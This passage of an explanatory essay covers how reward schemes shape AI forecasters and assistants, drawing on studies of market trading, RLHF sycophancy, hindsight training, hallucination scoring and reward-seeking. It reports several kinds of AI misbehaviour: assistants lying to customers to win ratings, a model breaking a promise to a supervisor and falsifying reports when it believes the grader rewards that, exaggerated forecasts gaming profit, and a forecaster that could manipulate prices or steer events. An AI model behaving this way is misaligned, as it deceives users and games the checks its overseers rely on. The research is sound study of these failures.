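Gu and colleagues also let an agent running Gemini 3 trade on Kalshi with $200 of real money for 26 days in April and May 2026. Every two hours, the agent compared its forecasts with current prices and adjusted its holdings. It traded in 129 markets, paid $26 in fees and finished with $360.67, a return of 80%. Without its three best and three worst trades, the return was 24%.

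One live trade from April shows how an agent can gain an edge over the market. The contract was on whether the US president would sign any executive orders between 19 and 25 April. The market price implied a 66% chance, apparently because an order was in the news. The agent found that the president had signed that order on 18 April, a day too early to count, and lowered its estimate to 31%. It bought "no" at 37 cents. The president signed no orders that week, and the agent made $19.23 on the market.

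The pilot shows that the rule can work despite fees, gaps between buying and selling prices, and partly filled orders. Gu and colleagues say the pilot was meant to show this and cannot establish a reliable trading advantage. They ran one model once, with no second agent using a different betting rule for comparison. They also left out types of market on which language models do badly, and $200 is too little to test what happens when a trader's orders move prices. One author works for Kalshi Research, part of the exchange on which the agent traded, and Kalshi has a commercial interest in evidence that good forecasters can profit there.

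An earlier trial with real money went much worse. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026) report in *Foresight Arena* that six leading language models traded for 57 days, and all of them lost between 16% and 31% on Kalshi. On Polymarket the average loss was only 1.1%. They take this gap as a sign that profit depends on timing, bet size and appetite for risk as well as forecasting skill. They calculate that even an accuracy edge of 0.02 in Brier loss takes about 350 resolved forecasts to detect reliably. The largest edge in the tests by Gu and colleagues was 0.0076, so a month of trading in 129 markets is far too little to separate skill from luck.

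### What the two measures add, and how to game them

Misses during disasters are worth counting, because a model's average score over thousands of ordinary days can look good even if it almost never predicts a record. But a forecaster graded only on those misses can improve its score by raising every forecast, as the extremist did. Reporting false alarms alongside misses exposes this and lets users decide how much weight to give each kind of error.

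Trading profit depends on both a forecast's accuracy and what other people already believed, which is different from how much was at stake. A 90% flood forecast earns nothing if the market price already implies 90%, even though it may save a farmer's herd, whereas a small edge on a football match can pay well.

Profit can also reward exaggeration. Suppose an event has a 60% chance and a contract on it costs 50 cents. Under the rule in Gu and colleagues' paper, an honest forecaster buys 0.2 of a contract and makes 2 cents on average. A forecaster who claims 90% buys 0.8 and makes 8 cents on average. Both earn 20% per dollar, so they would tie on a leaderboard of returns. In the older kind of prediction market, an automated market maker raises the price as a trader buys, and the extra cost exactly cancels the bonus for disagreement. The honest forecaster would then gain 1 cent on average, and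 the exaggerator would lose 8. An evaluator doesn't get this protection from trading on today's exchanges when the bets are too small to move the price.

Rewarding an AI system for trading profit is also risky because a system that holds a "yes" contract gains if the event happens. This outcome reward breaches consequence invariance once the system can influence events. The agent in the pilot could also sell before the outcome was known. If people followed its forecasts, a system with that option could buy contracts, publish an alarming forecast and sell after the price rose.

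Evaluators can compare a forecaster with the market without creating these incentives. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov subtract the forecaster's Brier loss from the Brier loss of the market price at the time of the forecast. Bet size does not affect the score, and a forecaster who cannot influence that price or the event can expect to score best by reporting an honest probability. The exaggerator in the last example would score worse than the market, despite the 8 cents of profit.

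## Rewarding AI assistants for approval, results and admitted uncertainty

Many people ask a general AI assistant which television to buy or how to settle a quarrel. The answer is usually a paragraph of advice, which can't be graded with a Brier score. Developers commonly reward the assistant for answers that people rate highly, but they could also reward it for how the advice turns out or for admitting that it doesn't know.

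### Approval

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters compare two answers to the same request. A reward model learns to predict their choices, and training pushes the assistant towards answers that the reward model scores highly. In the standard model of such comparisons, a rater prefers the first answer with probability

1/(1 + e^(−β(R₁ − R₂))),

where R₁ and R₂ are how good the two answers seem to the rater, and β is how consistently the rater picks the better-seeming one.

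Suppose a customer needs a television with 8K resolution and the shop has none. If the assistant says so, the disappointed customer values the answer at 3 out of 5. If the assistant lies and says that a 4K set is 8K, the pleased customer values the answer at 5. With β = 1, the customer prefers the lie 88% of the time. After taking the set home, the customer might value the lie at 1, and would then prefer the honest answer 88% of the time.

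A rater who could check the resolution immediately would not reward the lie. RLHF favours agreement over truth when raters enjoy hearing that they are right and can't or don't want to check the answer. Researchers use the term "sycophancy" for the resulting habit of telling users what they want to hear.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, trained small language models as shopping assistants and tracked both ratings and benefit to the customer. The benefit of buying a suitable product is the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so the best purchase scores 1. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying something unsuitable scores −1. As one model was trained on immediate ratings, its ratings rose and the benefit fell. After training, its average rating was 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but the average benefit was −0.71. With a different training algorithm, the averages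 were 0.95 and −0.51.

Other language models played the customers and raters in these tests, and only the assistant could see the products' specifications, which made lying easy. The results show how much ratings can differ from benefit, but they don't measure that difference in products people use. The evidence that the habit spreads to other subjects is also weak. Training on shopping ratings raised the score only from 0.685 to 0.700 on a general test of how much a model's answers shift with the user's stated preferences.

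Experiments suggest that user ratings fail to correct sycophancy because people prefer sycophantic responses. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people who discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic AI were less willing to take steps to repair it than people who used a less flattering one. Yet in two studies, users of the sycophantic AI rated its responses as better, trusted it more and were more likely to say they would return. A developer who chose between the two versions by user ratings would keep the sycophantic one, despite its effect on people's judgement.

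An exploratory analysis found that the sycophantic responses mentioned the other person and their point of view less often, which may explain the effect. The experiments measured intentions rather than behavior, and the user is not always the one who should repair a conflict. Users' preference for the flattering responses matters more here, because RLHF rewards approval.

Developers can reduce sycophancy once they have a test for it. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise training methods against ten known faults, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods significantly reduced the faults, and the improvement carried over to a held-out benchmark and to larger models. But a benchmark covers only the kinds of sycophancy its designers thought of, and a developer who keeps training for ratings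 will still reward the other kinds.

### Results

Liang and colleagues' remedy is to let raters see what the advice led to before they judge it. Real consequences may be slow, costly or harmful, so they simulate them:

1. A simulated customer talks to the assistant and decides what to buy, if anything.
2. A language model acting as a "world model" works out what happens next, such as whether the television turns out to be 8K.
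3. The rater judges the advice with this knowledge.
4. Training on the ratings proceeds as usual.

The experiments used 10,000 training comparisons each for shopping, restaurant recommendations and online courses. The model whose benefit had fallen to −0.71 reached +0.18 when trained with hindsight instead, while its average rating was 0.41 rather than 0.97. The benefit was still 0.12 when the assistant's own, smaller model simulated the consequences, which it did less accurately.

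They then tested two trained assistants with 200 people, who worked through shopping scenarios with set requirements. Participants rated the assistant when they made their decision. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and everyone rated the assistant again.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating at the time (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
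| Rating after the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People who used the ratings-trained assistant would have done better, on average, to buy nothing. Yet at the time they rated it about as highly as the other group rated its own assistant, which is good evidence that immediate ratings can miss serious deception. The evidence is weaker for ordinary conversations, because participants chose from a short menu of questions, read prepared replies and were not shopping for themselves.

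Hindsight measures the assistant's advice better, but it also gives the assistant a stake in outcomes. The world model can make its prediction without seeing the conversation, so if the customer picks the 4K set, the simulation produces a 4K set whatever the assistant said. The assistant therefore can't improve the simulated outcome by raising the customer's hopes, only by changing what the customer buys. But the reward still depends on what the customer ends up with, so it is an outcome reward. It breaches consequence invariance because the training signal depends on the simulated effects of the assistant's own answers.

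The difference matters when a lie would improve the decision. Suppose two 8K televisions cost $1,000 and $1,500 and are equally good, but half of customers assume the more expensive one is better. If the assistant describes both truthfully, the average benefit is 0.83. If it falsely says that the more expensive set is only 4K, everyone buys the cheaper one and the benefit is 1. A rater who sees only that the purchase succeeded would prefer the lie. Hindsight training therefore rewards honesty only to the extent that honest advice leads people to choose well. An assistant that lied to voters or patients in the same way could do much more harm.

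Raters can also miss the consequences of a choice not made. In the human study, people who bought nothing learned nothing more, so they would not have known to blame an assistant that wrongly told them no product was suitable. The same problem arises with any advisor whose rejected options are never tested. Liang and colleagues also tried "oracle" hindsight, which gives the rater full information about the outcome, but nobody has that information outside a simulation.

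Slow harms are another gap. Liang and colleagues prove that if raters see N steps of consequences, the part they miss can change the difference in value between two assistants by at most

γ^(N+1) × (r_max − r_min)/(1 − γ),

where γ is how much each step counts relative to the one before, and r_max and r_min are the best and worst possible rewards per step. Take monthly steps, γ = 0.9 and rewards between −1 and 1. A year of hindsight leaves an error of up to 5.1, out of a greatest possible difference of 20. Five years reduces it to 0.03. A shopper discovers a 4K screen in a day, but bad pension advice may take decades to show. The bound also takes the simulated consequences to be right, and a long simulation has more room for mistakes.

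### Admitted uncertainty

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) examine a more familiar reward, a mark for each correct answer. They asked an open-weight model for the birthday of Adam Kalai, one of the researchers, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates.

Such errors begin in the first stage of training, which uses an outcome-neutral objective, log loss on text. If nothing in the text reveals a person's birthday, the best the model can do is spread its probability evenly over 365 dates. Those probabilities are perfectly calibrated, but turning them into a flat statement of one date produces a falsehood 364 times out of 365.

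Kalai and colleagues prove that, apart from small correction terms, a model's rate of false statements is at least twice its error rate at sorting valid statements from invalid ones. For facts with no pattern to learn, the sorting error rate is close to 50%, so nearly every statement will be false. They also show that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, developers should expect the model to invent at least 20% of birthdays, even if the text contains no errors.

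Later training could teach the model to answer "I don't know", but most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 questions out of 100, and a guess on any of the others has a 10% chance of being right. A model that guesses on the other 40 scores 64 on average, with 36 false answers, and ranks above a model that answers "I don't know" and scores 60.

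Kalai and colleagues propose announcing a confidence target t with each question. A correct answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t). A model whose answer is right with probability p then expects

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t),

which is positive only if p exceeds t. With t = 0.75 the penalty is 3 and the expected score is 4p − 3. (The paper prints a penalty of 2 for this target, but its own formula gives 3. With a penalty of 2, answering would pay above 67%.) The guessing model's total in the example falls from 64 to −44, while the other model keeps its 60.

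| Target | Penalty for an error | Expected score at 60% confidence | At 80% | At 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 75% | 3 | −0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 90% | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 | 0.5 |

This score has the same form as the net benefit used in medicine, with correct and wrong answers in place of needed and needless treatments. The target puts all the weight on a single threshold, so honesty is always optimal, but the score is not strictly proper because at t = 0.75 a model that is 76% sure and one that is 99% sure should both answer.

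Announcing the target makes the stakes explicit. A quiz player can set it at zero, while a nurse checking a drug dose can set it at 95%, which makes the penalty for a wrong answer 19. If developers instead trained the assistant on a hidden penalty of 3, it would decline to answer both users at 70% confidence, and neither would know why. With an announced target, one assistant can serve both, much as one weather forecast can serve growers with different costs.

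Users would learn more if the assistant also stated its confidence, but the reward for this needs care because the assistant chooses the answer as well. If developers rewarded only a low Brier loss on the stated confidence, the assistant could give an absurd answer, state 0% confidence and get a perfect score. Confidence targets suggest a solution. Multiply each score by 1 − t, so that a correct answer earns 1 − t and a wrong one costs t, and average over all targets from 0 to 1. An assistant with stated confidence q answers whenever the target is below q, and its average score is

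½ [y − (q − y)²],

where y is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not. This is the payment for an advisor with a share in the principal's project, except that success now means being right. The absurd answer earns nothing. The assistant does best by giving the answer most likely to be correct and stating its true confidence. For settled facts such as birthdays, the bonus for being right creates no dangerous stake, because the assistant can't change them. For questions about the future, it would give the assistant a reason to make its answers come true.

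Kalai and colleagues support their proposal with an argument about incentives, not with a trained model, and training could go wrong in ways the argument doesn't cover. Suppose an assistant is right half the time but can't yet tell which half. With a penalty of 3, answering every question scores −1 on average and answering none scores 0, so the assistant might learn to refuse everything before it learns to recognise what it knows. Starting with a low target might prevent this. It does seem possible for the assistant to learn to recognise what it knows, since earlier work cited by Kalai and colleagues found that a model's internal activity carries information about whether its answers are accurate.

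They would change how the main benchmarks are scored instead of adding new tests for invented facts. Developers compete on the main benchmarks, and a model that gained points on a separate honesty test by admitting uncertainty would still lose points on the main ones.

### Learning to please the grader

An assistant might learn the behaviour that a reward was meant to teach, or it might learn to work out what its grader wants and supply that. The two look identical as long as the grader rewards what the developers intended. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls the second tendency reward-seeking and measures it by changing what a model believes about its grader.

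The researchers fine-tuned two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy's documents described OpenAI's automatic grader as preferring double quotation marks in code and OpenAI's leadership as preferring single ones. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. If each copy wrote code in the style its grader supposedly preferred, the model was following the grader over the leadership. The documents had to give the grader and the leadership opposite preferences, because a model trained only on the grader's preference might infer that everyone else shared it.

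The researchers first tried the method on models they had trained to please the grader, the users or the leadership. It correctly identified whom each model was trained to please in nearly every comparison, although the model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader on three of four tests. They then applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of reinforcement learning that aimed at capability and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later versions more often favoured the grader over users, leadership and European law. When the documents described a conflict between two of these other authorities, the results changed much less during training.

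In another test, this one of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could then complete its task only by breaking the promise.

| How often the model broke its promise | Early version | Late version |
|---|---|---|
| Documents state that the grader rewards finishing the task and the leadership wants honesty | 40% | 87% |
| Documents state the reverse | 24% | 9% |

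The gap between the two beliefs grew from 0.7 to 4.2 in log-odds. The late version had broken its promise at close to the 87% rate before reading any of the documents, so they did not teach it to lie. It became honest when it learned that its grader rewarded honesty, even though it also learned from the documents that the leadership wanted the task finished. A second test, on falsifying reports, showed the same pattern.

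This is strong evidence that one model became more sensitive to its grader during training, but the evidence about other models is mixed. A version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that had learned to cheat on coding tests sided with the grader far more than the original did. The average gap rose from 33 to 86 percentage points, but for Kimi K2.5 it rose only from 2 to 15. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) reports finding no effect when the experiment was tried on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training. That was a course project, and Højmark and colleagues warn that a null result may only mean the documents failed to change the model's behaviour. Their own tests were mostly short programming tasks, and the trend was weaker in two of the four main ones.

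Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that reward is only one of several aims that training could favour about equally, and that training is far from certain to produce any of them. A test with questions only about graders could miss the other aims.

### How an unrewarded trait spreads

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, presents a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) takes a similar approach with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. In its simplest form, the equation gives the change in a trait's frequency as

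Cov(w, z)/w̄,

where z is 1 for attempts that show the trait and 0 for the rest, w is the reward for each attempt, and w̄ is the average reward.

Suppose a model reasons about its grader in 20 of 100 attempts, and 12 of those succeed. Of the other 80 attempts, 40 succeed. If training reinforces successful attempts equally and drops the rest, reasoning about the grader rises from 20% to 23% (12 of 52), though nobody rewarded that reasoning itself. In a small simulation in *Trait Hitchhiking*, an unrewarded trait likewise spread if it was correlated with good actions and declined if correlated with bad ones. A trait that never appeared could not spread. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a related rule for a common training algorithm, in which the push towards a behaviour in each batch is proportional to its frequency times its average advantage. A behaviour found in 10% of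 attempts with an advantage of 0.5 gets five times the push of one found in 1% with an advantage of 1.

The essay *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to suggest that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. Working out what the grader will reward can help in every task, unlike tricks that are specific to one task. This is a hypothesis, but developers do train general assistants on many kinds of tasks.

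By contrast, if a predictor is rewarded only by a proper score and people have resolved its training questions correctly, it gets the best expected score by reporting its honest probability, so training creates no conflict between satisfying the grader and telling the truth. If the same rule grades every question, thinking about the grader also brings little advantage over thinking about the event. And if developers fit the predictor directly to recorded outcomes, instead of letting it try answers and reinforcing the successful ones, its training doesn't involve reinforcement learning, which Højmark and colleagues suspect is the main cause.

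None of this proves that such a predictor would lack aims of its own. A predictor that had learned to report whatever will score well would give the same answers in training as one that had learned to report what the evidence supports, but the two could behave differently after deployment. If the reward-seeking predictor believed that someone was still scoring its live forecasts, it would have a reason to steer events towards whatever it could predict best, even though its training never rewarded steering.

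Researchers could adapt the method of Højmark and colleagues, who did not test forecasters, to the language models that Turtel and colleagues trained on proper scores. One copy of a model would be given documents stating that its grader uses the Brier score, and another would be given documents stating that its grader uses the improper linear score, under which the best report for a 10% chance is zero. A predictor that follows the evidence should report 10% in both cases, whereas a reward-seeker would move towards zero in the second.
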